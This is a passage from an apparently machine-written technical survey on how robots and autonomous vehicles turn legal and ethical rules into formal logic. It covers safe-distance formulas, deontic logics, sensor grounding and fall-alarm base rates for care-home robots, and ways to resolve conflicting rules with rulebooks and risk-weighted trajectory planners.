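Researchers have taken this translation furthest in traffic law. German law generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, has a similar rule. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2020) points out that the convention does not define how large a safe distance is.

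Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, split each traffic rule into a premise, which states when it applies, and a conclusion, which states the required behaviour. They add the negation of every exception to the premise, then break the terms down until a computer can calculate each one. For example, the ban on passing on the right applies only if the car is not in an acceleration lane and traffic is not dense, among other conditions. The law also requires an overtaking car to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes. A court had set the required difference at 10 km/h for trucks, so the researchers used that figure for cars. They also found a contradiction in the law. Traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn, and the text does not make merging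 an exception.

In LTL, the distance rule is G(car ahead → safe distance). Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use a definition of safe distance that is equivalent to:

d = v²/(2b) − v₁²/(2b₁) + v·t

Here v is the car's own speed, b is how hard it can brake, and t is its reaction time, while v₁ and b₁ are the speed and braking of the car in front. The formula compares where the two cars would stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves, for a similar model, that the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so a program does not need to check the moments in between.

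Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Lin and colleagues set the reaction time t at 0.4 seconds and the following car's braking rate b at 6 m/s². If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s², then d = 33.3 − 20 + 8 = 21.3 metres. With a reaction time of one second, d rises to 33.3 metres. If the reaction time is 0.4 seconds and both cars brake at 6 m/s², d is only 8 metres. Whether a car following at 25 metres is breaking the law therefore depends on reaction times and braking rates that the law does not specify.

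Esterle and colleagues applied their version, with a one-second reaction time, to recordings of real traffic. German drivers were too close about 8% of the time and Chinese drivers about 4%. These drivers may have been breaking the law, but the formula may also be stricter than the law, since the German text includes the words "as a rule", whereas G means "always".

Legal expertise could help to settle such questions. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, drew on court decisions as well as the German regulations and the Vienna Convention. But only two of the many formalisations that Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff reviewed took account of judicial decisions and lawyers' feedback. Rizaldi and Immler's checker has a machine-checked proof that it applies their definition correctly, but such a proof cannot show that a court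 would accept the definition.

Formalised laws can also conflict. In one of Lin and colleagues' test scenarios, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s, too fast to restore the safe distance by braking gently. Braking hard would have broken another German rule, which forbids braking abruptly without reason. Their software resolved the conflict with an emergency stop, which their formula for the braking rule counts as a good reason to brake abruptly.

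### Bringsjord's programme

Traffic formulas describe acceptable behaviour. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) more ambitiously proposes that robots use a deontic logic chosen by humans to prove each action permissible before taking it. It also proposes that they perform every obligatory action, except where obligations conflict.

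People first choose an ethical code. Engineers then translate it into a logic and add general facts about time, events and actions, and specific ones such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover searches for a proof that the proposed action is permissible. If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends the action and consults human overseers. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a robot that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one.

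Their example concerns two robots in an intensive-care unit. One looks after a patient on life support, and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save money. Standard deontic logic has no place for agents, so Bringsjord and colleagues use a logic developed by John Horty and axiomatised by Yuko Murakami, which can express that a particular robot ought to see to it that something happens. They compare four codes:

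| What the code requires | Does it guarantee the best outcome? |
|---|---|
| The first robot ends life support | No |
| The first robot ends life support and the second delays the drug | No |
| The second robot does not delay the drug | No |
| The second robot does not delay the drug and the first maintains life support | Yes |

The best outcome is that both patients receive proper care. The code that protects only the patient in pain does not forbid the other robot to end life support, so the prover cannot rule out that it will do so. This result is useful because it exposes a gap in a code that contains nothing objectionable. However, Bringsjord and colleagues ranked the outcomes by hand. They also assumed that the robots always fulfil their strictest obligations, so the proof tests the code but not whether the robots will follow it.

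They acknowledge three difficulties. Their method did not handle situations in which somebody has already broken a duty, and they cite Chisholm's paradox as the reason this is hard. Proof search can be slow, although they expected a robot to need no more than four million formulas and thought provers could already handle that many. The approach also cannot work where people cannot state an ethical code.

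### The doctrine of double effect

Bringsjord's later work used richer logics built on the event calculus, a formalism for recording how events change what is true. For example, if a robot enters a room at 3:01, "the robot is in the room" is true from then until a later event ends it. These logics can add operators for belief, intention and obligation to this timeline.

In 2017 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used such a logic to formalise the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. In their version, an action is acceptable under these conditions:

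- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

They tested it on trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people. Diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person can satisfy the conditions, but pushing someone into its path cannot, because that person's death or injury is the means of stopping it.

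If the care-home robot enters the resident's room after a thud, the resident loses some privacy, but that loss doesn't help the rescue. If the robot reads the resident's diary to find out which pills they took, it gets the information by invading their privacy. A rule that only added up benefits and harms could treat these cases the same. To apply the doctrine, a program needs an explicit record of the robot's intentions and of which effect leads to which, and many learned planners keep no such record.

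### Testing a logic before deployment

Designers can compare the many available logics using LogiKEy, a framework by Benzmüller and colleagues for trying out different logics, ethical theories and test cases with the same tools. LogiKEy translates each deontic logic into higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and functions as well as individual things. Higher-order logic already has mature theorem provers, so nobody has to write a new one for each deontic logic.

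In the translation, a deontic statement becomes a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. O(p/q) becomes the statement that, among the worlds where q is true, p is true in every world that is at least as good as all the others. All of system E takes about 30 lines of code in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues give a theorem that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

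Their test case comes from the European Union's data protection law and has the same structure as the care home's rules. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them. A separate agreement requires it to keep data that it has processed lawfully. In this case, the company has processed some data unlawfully.

In standard deontic logic, one tool could find no situation in which all these statements were true, and another derived a contradiction within milliseconds. From that contradiction, a prover deduced an obligation to kill Mary, who is named in the file but has nothing to do with the data. In system E, the tools found a consistent situation, and the obligation to kill Mary no longer followed. The reported queries for system E do not include whether the company should now erase the data. If a user asked this without a condition, the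 answer would be to keep the data, for the same reason that the care-home robot would be told not to report its entry.

LogiKEy can also handle larger theories. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used it to check the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. The software helped them find and repair some minor faults in the argument. But no program can settle every question in higher-order logic, and the tools that search for counterexamples can check only finite situations. These tools gave no useful results for one logic of time and action that requires infinitely many states.

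### Compiling SLEEC rules into classical logic

Troquard and colleagues argue that SLEEC rules do not need a special logic at all. They begin with the word "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she will be absent if she is in Rome, but does not strictly imply it, because she might join remotely. They therefore translate "p unless q" as "if not q, then p", and leave the words after "in which case" to cover the other possibility. Townsend's curtain rule becomes three ordinary conditionals:

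- asked ∧ dressed → must open
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → must keep closed ∧ must explain
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → must open

The translation treats "must open" as a single yes-or-no variable with no operator inside it, so Chisholm's paradox cannot arise. The care home's rules then imply "must stay out" and "must report", and no axiom connects these to anything else. But a program also cannot derive one duty from another, such as a duty to open a closed door from a duty to reach the resident behind it. Troquard and colleagues leave such steps to the robot's planner.

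They also wrote the curtain rule in two logic-programming languages, Prolog and Answer Set Programming, which treat a statement as false if the program cannot establish that it is true. If the program has no record that the user is dressed, the robot assumes they are undressed and keeps the curtains closed. This default is cautious for curtains but dangerous for falls, because if a microphone broke, the robot would assume that nobody had fallen.

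### What each logic costs to compute

More expressive logics are usually harder to compute. The difficulties below are for the basic version of each logic, in the worst case:

| Logic | What it adds | What it lacks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled SLEEC rules | Conditions and exceptions | Time; duties derived from duties | Exponential time with known general methods |
| Standard deontic logic | Duties derived from duties | Consistent contrary-to-duty rules | At least as hard as compiled SLEEC rules |
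| Dyadic system E | Duties that depend on circumstances | Automatic step to what to do now | Always solvable in principle |
| Defeasible logic | Priorities and withdrawn conclusions | Conclusions that survive new facts | Time proportional to the size of the rules |
| Input/output logic | Norms without truth values | Direct fit with standard provers | Similar to compiled SLEEC rules for the simplest operation |
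| Linear temporal logic | Order of events | Permission; degrees of violation unless engineers add them | At least as hard as compiled SLEEC rules |
| Higher-order logic | Almost any of the above | A guarantee of an answer | Not solvable in general |

Troquard and colleagues proved the result for compiled SLEEC rules. They also found that a program can always solve the problem quickly if every condition is negative and every obligation positive, but few realistic rules would fit this form.

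These worst cases matter less for a care robot with few conditions to check. Ten yes-or-no conditions have only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Engineers can also do the heaviest computation in advance. Esterle and colleagues converted each LTL formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves from one state to another as events occur, and used it to monitor traffic step by step. A designer could likewise use theorem provers to check the rules for contradictions before deployment, and install only the compiled rules or automata on the robot.

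## From sensor readings to the facts that rules mention

With its exception for falls, R1 became G((enter ∧ ¬fall) → consent). A rule layer can apply this formula only if other software determines whether "enter", "fall" and "consent" are true at each moment. Grounding means linking such words to something the robot can detect or compute.

### How a measurement becomes a fact

"Enter" is the easiest of the three. The usual method, described by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, is a labelling function that takes the robot's state, such as its position on a floor plan, and returns the set of statements that are true there. If a statement depends on a quantity, the program compares it with a limit. For example, "the robot is at least a metre from the door" is true if the distance minus one metre is zero or more. The difference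 also shows how safely the statement holds. A robot at 1.02 metres passes by two centimetres, which may be less than the error in its position estimate. LTL discards this margin, but it is kept in a related language called signal temporal logic.

Facts about people and objects take more steps to derive. Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Patient Monitoring with AI*, describe their company's camera system for patients at high risk of falling, which ran in 11 hospitals. Once a second, a neural network marks each person, bed and chair in the image, labels each person as patient, staff or other, and attaches confidence scores. Simple rules then turn these detections into facts. "Patient alone" is true when the average number of people detected is below two and at least one of them is a patient. The software smooths the result over five seconds, so a brief detection error is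 less likely to change it.

The software turns a confidence score into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold for "person" makes the software less likely to miss a resident under a blanket, but more likely to count a coat on a hook as a resident. The scores are not necessarily probabilities, so a detection with a score of 0.9 may be correct much less than 90% of the time.

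The resulting fact goes into the world model, where the rule layer looks it up. Stored facts go out of date. "The resident is in the dining room" may be true at 2:40 and false at 3:00, so each entry needs a timestamp and an expiry time. The world model also limits which rules can be written. If the robot has no label for visitors, no rule can treat them differently from staff. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) shows that the choice of basic statements affects which tasks a designer can specify, sometimes in counter-intuitive ways. Newer rule layers, including RoboGuard, which checks plans written by language models, also depend on what the world model can represent.

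### Correct rules with wrong inputs

The American company Cruise programmed its driverless cars to either pull over or stay where they were after a collision, depending on the type of impact. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly classified this as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise later confirmed that the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

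People can supply wrong inputs too. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport safety investigator, the car then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. A rule layer that relied on the assistant's answer would have recorded no violation.

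### What a fall alarm means

Even an accurate detector can supply mostly wrong inputs if the event is rare. Suppose that the care-home robot's fall detector catches 95% of falls and gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nobody has fallen. One check in 1,000 involves a real fall. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 95 | 5 | 100 |
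| No fall | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The probability that an alarm means a fall is 95/5,090, or about 1.9%. The detector is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of a fall almost 19-fold and no alarm lowers it to about one in 19,000. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of checks would raise the 1.9% to 49%, while catching every fall would raise it only to 2.0%.

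Field tests show the same problem. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* reports that one detector raised no alarm in 95.5% of cases without a fall, which still meant more than five false alarms an hour. In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, nine residents of a care facility wore sensors for a total of 214 hours. The system detected the only fall and gave 10 false alarms, although it had given none when five young adults wore it.

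R2 requires the robot to go to a resident who "may have fallen". Taken literally, that wording covers a 1.9% chance of a fall, but it also covers the 0.1% chance before any alarm. If the robot enters after every alarm, it will make about 53 needless entries for each fallen resident it reaches. Because R1 now exempts falls, the rule layer will treat all of these entries as permitted. Staff who read the rules would expect entries without consent to be for emergencies, but about 98% of them would be mistakes.

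Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad each error is. At 1.9%, entering is worthwhile if leaving a fallen resident on the floor is more than about 53 times as bad as a needless entry. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) cites a study of people over 90 in which three in ten of those who fell lay on the floor for an hour or more. Many carers might therefore accept that ratio, though residents whom the robot wakes every night might not. The threshold looks like a technical setting but expresses a value judgement, so staff and residents should have a say in it.

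R2 could also require different responses at different probabilities. Tumova and colleagues describe logics whose formulas refer to uncertainty itself, such as a rule that a robot must slow down while its position is uncertain. In the care home, a 1% chance of a fall might require the robot to go to the door and call out, and a 10% chance might allow it to enter. Junca and Junca's monitoring device already works partly this way, since it asks "Are you okay?" after an alarm.

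Silence is stronger evidence of a fall during the day than at night. Suppose that 60% of fallen residents don't answer. If 5% of the others fail to answer during the day, silence raises the probability of a fall from 1.9% to 19%. If 40% of the others sleep through the question at night, silence raises it only to 2.8%. A second, equally accurate detector would raise the probability from 1.9% to 27%, provided that its errors were independent of the first one's. They might not be, since a dropped book could trigger false alarms from both a microphone and a vibration sensor.

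At 1.9%, the robot should treat "may have fallen" as a reason to go to the door, call out and gather more evidence. If a resident might be asleep and the robot has no second sensor, the robot should alert a nurse.

### From distance to dignity

Distance and location are relatively easy to derive from sensor readings because they have physical definitions, so engineers can measure the error. Roles such as patient or visitor are harder because they depend on clothing, behaviour and context. Gabriel and colleagues' system identified patients with an F1 score of 0.98 (which combines missed and false detections, with 1 being perfect). An earlier version agreed with human observation logs about 82% of the time on whether a patient was alone. People labelling the images treated patients in street clothes as exceptions. Care-home residents usually wear their own clothes, so the system might do worse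 with them.

Robots can handle consent partly by keeping records. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes storing who consented, to which actions, where, for how long, with what exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission to another robot. Once such a record exists, R1 needs only a lookup. Filling in the record is harder, because a resident who calls "come in" specifies almost none of these details. Consent also becomes outdated, and earlier work that Haklidir cites found that people can express it through gaze, distance or not objecting.

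Haklidir's untested design calculates when a robot should ask for consent again. It adds up weighted scores for how irreversible the action is, how old and how vague the consent is, and how many robots have passed it on. In the worked example, a robot about to give a patient medicine scores 0.495. It asks because the threshold is 0.45, but at 0.5 it would not. Haklidir acknowledges that the weights and threshold need empirical work.

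Even a clear "yes" may not be properly informed consent. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, 2025) questions whether people can give such consent to a robot that smiles or hesitates like a person, because this behaviour triggers social instincts. A robot can record the "yes" correctly without detecting that influence.

Distress has no agreed definition that a sensor could test. The closest well-studied condition is agitation in dementia. In *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes*, Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues (2025) used motion sensors, sleep mats and other household data from 63 people. Their software correctly identified 71% of the eight-day periods with agitation and 75% of those without. Sorting its estimates into traffic-light bands to focus on the confident ones raised the figure for periods without agitation to 90%. Estimates covering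 eight days could help a doctor review a patient's week, but a robot couldn't use them to determine whether the resident in front of it is upset.

Researchers disagree about whether sensors can reliably detect agitation in people with dementia. *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* (Malioukis, Snead and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies and concludes that wearable sensors can do so, especially with models fitted to each person, though it calls the research early. *Multimodal sensing and machine learning for continuous monitoring of agitation in dementia* (Bono, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says there is "currently no way to robustly detect agitation". The second view seems the safer basis for a rule that has to work in real time.

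Dignity is harder still, because the same action can respect one person and humiliate another. Caregivers interviewed for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) said they often chose not to correct a disoriented person. One participant wanted the robot to know whether someone "likes being told or asked". A robot could store and follow that preference, which would ground one small part of dignity.

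### Several kinds of evidence, one arbiter

These differences are the main reason Dennis and Fisher proposed an ethical arbiter in 2018. They argue that no single method can supply all the evidence. A simulator can predict whether somebody will be hurt, but not whether an action threatens their free will. Simulating how information spreads may reveal privacy risks on social media, but is unlikely to be enough to assess them within a family or a group of health workers. Sometimes the robot has to ask the person involved. In one of their examples, a home robot checks that a smoker knows the risks and, if so, lets them smoke.

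Each module that supplies the arbiter with evidence therefore uses its own method. In the care home, one module might track falls, another might keep the consent records, and a third might judge politeness, which Dennis and Fisher include in their diagram. A module can also report how certain its evidence is, how severe the effect would be and whom it would affect, so the arbiter could respond differently to a 1.9% and a 27% chance of a fall. Engineers could also replace the fall detector without rewriting the rules.

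Dennis and Fisher say that the architecture solves none of the problems they identify. The systems they reviewed mostly used very simple evidence or were given it ready-made, and Arkin assumed accurate target discrimination for his weapons governor.

Gordon Briggs, a researcher in human-robot interaction, argues that there is a more basic difficulty, because even a trivial rule requires a robot to judge what is relevant and to have theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. R3, for example, requires the robot to tell the resident about an entry, but a robot that announces this to somebody who is asleep, or whose hearing aid is on the bedside table, has not told them anything. It has to estimate what the resident heard and understood, and recognise that the hearing aid is relevant and the colour of the curtains isn't. Separate evidence modules don't remove this difficulty,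 because somebody still has to decide which features each module should look for.

### What vision-language models change

In 2018, engineers generally needed a separate detector for each term. Vision-language models, which take images or video along with text, can now answer questions about almost any term without special training. Junca and Junca tested one, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on clips from a thermal camera, and compared it with a hand-written rule and a classifier trained on laboratory falls:

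| Method | Laboratory falls caught | Visible staged falls caught at home | False alarms in clips of ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 94% | 7 of 9 | 76 of 395 |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 6 of 9 | 45 of 395 |
| Gemini, original prompt | 69% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 395 |
| Gemini, one sentence removed | 83% | 9 of 9 | 0 of 73 |

The older methods did better in the laboratory but gave 14 to 24 false alarms a day in the home. The home results come from a single room. The researchers work for the company developing the device, and they staged the falls there themselves. Because the home test covered only 76 hours of ordinary life, they could not rule out that Gemini would give about one false alarm a day.

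The sentence they removed had told Gemini that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. They had added it because an earlier prompt led the model to report falls that weren't visible on camera. But Gemini also applied it to people lying at the edge of the picture, and in many of these cases its explanation described somebody collapsing before it answered "no fall". Without the sentence, it counted two deliberate lie-downs as falls. The wording of the prompt therefore acted as a threshold, but one harder to adjust than a number. Identical requests also produced different answers for 4% of the laboratory clips. A typical home clip took 21 seconds to process, which is slow for a rule that requires action at once.

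Vision-language models have made less progress with people's inner states. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) found that four models' judgements of whether an individual student was engaged matched the correct labels little more often than chance. The best two, CLIP and GPT-4o, did much better on whole classroom scenes. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models may do better.

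These models can also help write the basic statements that rules use, but the numbers in those statements have to come from another source. In *Video2STL* (2026), a model writes the statements in symbolic form, and separate software fits their thresholds and time limits to successful runs by the particular robot.

Junca and Junca recommend keeping policy out of the prompt. The model would report only observations that people can check, such as where the person ended up, whether the landing was visible and when it happened. Ordinary code would then determine what counts as a fall, given the camera's position in that room. The care home's staff could change what "may have fallen" means without changing how the model describes the video.

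## Choosing when rules conflict

R1's exception for falls, a defeater, settles the conflict with R2 only if the robot knows whether the resident has fallen. After a thud at three in the morning, the robot has only a probability of a fall, such as the 1.9% after an alarm in the earlier example. It can enter at once, or it can call out from the door and wait for a minute. Entering intrudes on somebody who is probably asleep, but waiting may leave a fallen resident on the floor longer.

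### Weights and priorities at the bedroom door

One method is a weighted sum, in which the designers assign a penalty to each kind of violation and the robot chooses the option with the lowest total expected penalty. Suppose that the care home's staff set the penalty for an intrusion at 1 and the penalty for delaying help to a fallen resident at 0.1 per second. If the probability of a fall is p, calling from the door, which delays help by 60 seconds, has an expected penalty of 60 × 0.1 × p, or 6p. When p is 1.9%, this is about 0.11, so calling is better than entering, which has a penalty of 1. When p is 50%, it is 3, so entering is better. The robot switches from calling to entering at about 17%.

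The staff make a moral judgement when they choose the penalties. At 0.1 per second, an extra minute on the floor is six times as bad as an intrusion. At 1 per second, calling would carry a penalty of 1.14 at a probability of 1.9%, and the robot would enter after every alarm. The sum also leaves out any harm that has no assigned penalty, such as waking the resident by calling.

Strict priority needs no such exchange rate. The designers rank the rules, and the robot compares its options on the highest-ranked rule, using the next rule only to break a tie. This is called a lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries sort words. If R2 comes first, the robot enters whether the chance of a fall is 1.9% or 50%. It would enter even without an alarm, because a 1 in 19,000 chance is still greater than zero. R1 would then have almost no effect. The staff could set a minimum probability for R2, but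 choosing that threshold is also a value judgement.

With a partial order, designers rank only the pairs of rules they are sure about. One option is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. If one option breaks only rule R1, the other breaks only rule R2, and nobody has ranked R1 against R2, neither option is at least as good as the other, and the method gives no answer.

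| Method | Fall probability 1.9% | Fall probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Call | Enter |
| Strict priority, R2 first | Enter | Enter |
| Strict priority, R1 first | Call | Call |
| Partial order, R1 and R2 unranked | No answer | No answer |

A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority if each rule is either broken or not. With four ranked rules, designers can use weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) scores self-driving software this way. This fails if violations can be of any size, because a large enough violation of a minor rule will outweigh a small violation of the top one.

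### The plan that violates least

Sometimes every available plan breaks a rule. Minimum-violation planning then selects the plan that breaks the rules least, so it needs a measure of how badly a plan breaks each one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, illustrate this with a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the violation is scored as 0 below the limit and 1 above it, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly does not lower its score by slowing down again. They therefore measure how long the car is above the limit, and optionally multiply this by how far its peak speed exceeds the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

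R1 has the same problem. If it counts only entry without consent, staying for an hour is no worse than staying for ten seconds. Counting the seconds spent in the room would give the robot a reason to leave.

Different ways of measuring violations of the same rule can favour different plans. Chang and colleagues measured violations of the rule about keeping a distance from other vehicles in two ways. Taking the largest violation on a journey favours a car that is often slightly too close over one that is very close once, whereas adding up all the violations can favour the opposite. When they checked whether only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, their software's preferred journey changed in 69 comparisons and the deciding rule changed in 171.

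### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, specified how its cars should behave with a "rulebook", a set of rules with a partial order of priority. Each rule is a function that takes a complete course of events, including the movements of other road users, and returns a violation score of zero or more. If the designers rank every rule, the partial order becomes a strict one.

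In one example, a car comes up behind an obstacle and has four options:

- A: stop behind it.
- B: squeeze past without leaving the lane.
- C: cross the lane line to leave more room.
- D: cross the line and take a longer path.

In a rulebook from Censi and colleagues, the rule against getting stuck has the highest priority and the rule favouring short paths has the lowest. Between them are two rules, on staying in the lane and keeping clear of obstacles, which aren't ranked against each other. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a specification can leave such choices to the manufacturer. When they ranked lane keeping above clearance, their planner squeezed past a stationary vehicle, and when they ranked clearance higher, it crossed the lane line.

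Censi and colleagues prove that manufacturers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any existing preference. A manufacturer can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into one score (for example, a weighted sum), or add a new rule at the bottom. A government could therefore publish a basic rulebook and let each company add detail.

Another of their tests shows the ethical risk of strict priority. They fed the planner data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to brake and so lowered the impact speed. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way at a higher speed. Under a strict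 ranking, it would do this to avoid a collision that was its own fault, however much faster the resulting crash was.

nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200, in a dozen or so priority groups. They thought that human safety clearly belonged at the top but that every other priority between groups was open to discussion.

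Chang and colleagues later tested whether a rulebook matches what people want. They formalised 19 driving rules, sorted them into seven groups, and ranked the groups. They then used five of the groups to compare pairs of journeys in 92 scenarios, and checked the results against people's preferences. The results matched those preferences 80.9% of the time. This is close to the best one could expect, because a typical individual agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time.

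Agreement rose to 85–86% with a separate ranking for each scenario, although the rankings were apparently fitted and scored on the same judgements. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard rulebook favoured swerving to keep the required distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. A rulebook can't reflect this preference unless its rules distinguish between the car approaching people and people approaching the car.

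Computing a plan can also take too long. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) notes that the computation needed to handle ranked preferences has limited their use in real-time systems, and presents a faster approximate method for several interacting vehicles. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) instead converts a fully ranked rulebook into a single score that standard software can optimise.

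### Sharing risk among road users

A car that moves away from a truck may move closer to a cyclist, so even an ordinary manoeuvre can shift risk from one person to another. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that uses a weighted sum to distribute this risk. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to each road user on each path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses factors such as mass, speed and angle of impact, but not age or gender.

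The planner sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others remain. It then normally picks the path with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and progress. The risk cost is:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

The weights w set the importance of each term:

- J_B is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
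- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 to reduce its influence.
- J_R is a discount on the risks of people who are partly responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The discount is meant never to be complete, so that the car always gives some weight to a rule-breaker's safety. But the formula as written divides J_B, but not J_R, by the number of road users. With ten road users, these two terms together would reward the car for endangering someone who was 20% responsible. This is presumably a mistake, since Geisslinger and colleagues say the discount should never have this effect.

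Suppose that a car is driving between a truck and a cyclist, and that the greatest possible harm is the same on either path. Ignoring the truck driver, the risks in millionths might be:

| Path | Car | Cyclist | Average (J_B) | Difference (J_E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the truck | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Closer to the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

If both terms have a weight of 1, the costs are 6 and 7, so the car moves towards the truck. With weights of 0.53 for the average and 0.12 for the difference, the costs are 2.36 and 2.07, so it moves towards the cyclist.

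Those second weights come from a survey of 247 people in Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. On average, their answers implied a weight of 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for the greatest harm and 11.7% for equality. Most of them were men aged 20 to 30, so they are a poor guide to what the public wants. Geisslinger then ran planners with different weights through 2,000 simulated scenarios and added up the harm from collisions:

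| Planner | Harm to the car | Harm to other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists (included in others) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Car's own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No account of risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

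Compared with a planner that protected only its own car, the survey weights cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% and raised harm to the car by 6%. Equality alone was best for pedestrians and cyclists, but it greatly increased harm to the car and hardly reduced total harm to everyone else. Minimising the greatest possible harm, a principle meant to protect the worst-off, did almost as badly as ignoring risk, probably because it treats a very unlikely crash as seriously as a likely one.

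These figures do not predict accidents on real roads. Many of the scenarios were deliberately difficult, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths without reacting to the car. For that reason, the tests also left out the discount for responsibility. Setting a maximum acceptable risk of 0.00001 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter limit of 0.000001 raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to crashes that can happen when the car slows down or stops and the traffic behind never brakes.

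The philosophers Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the planner in 2023. According to the summary by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose one another. A weighted sum still produces an answer when principles conflict, but someone who believes the worst-off should come first may not be satisfied with giving them 35% of the weight.

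Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. For example, a driver with the car in their blind spot can't predict its movements as well as the car can predict theirs. Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner averages the risk from both points of view. In 683 simulated scenarios, the risk to the car was 7.5–8.7% higher than with a planner that used only the car's viewpoint, and the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4–22.3% lower. However, the researchers had to set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the car.

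### Learning a principle from ethicists

Designers can also have people judge particular cases and let a program infer the principle behind their answers. GenEth, developed by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, does this with the judgements of professional ethicists. It scores two options on each relevant duty and subtracts one set of scores from the other. It then learns which combinations of differences make one option preferable to the other.

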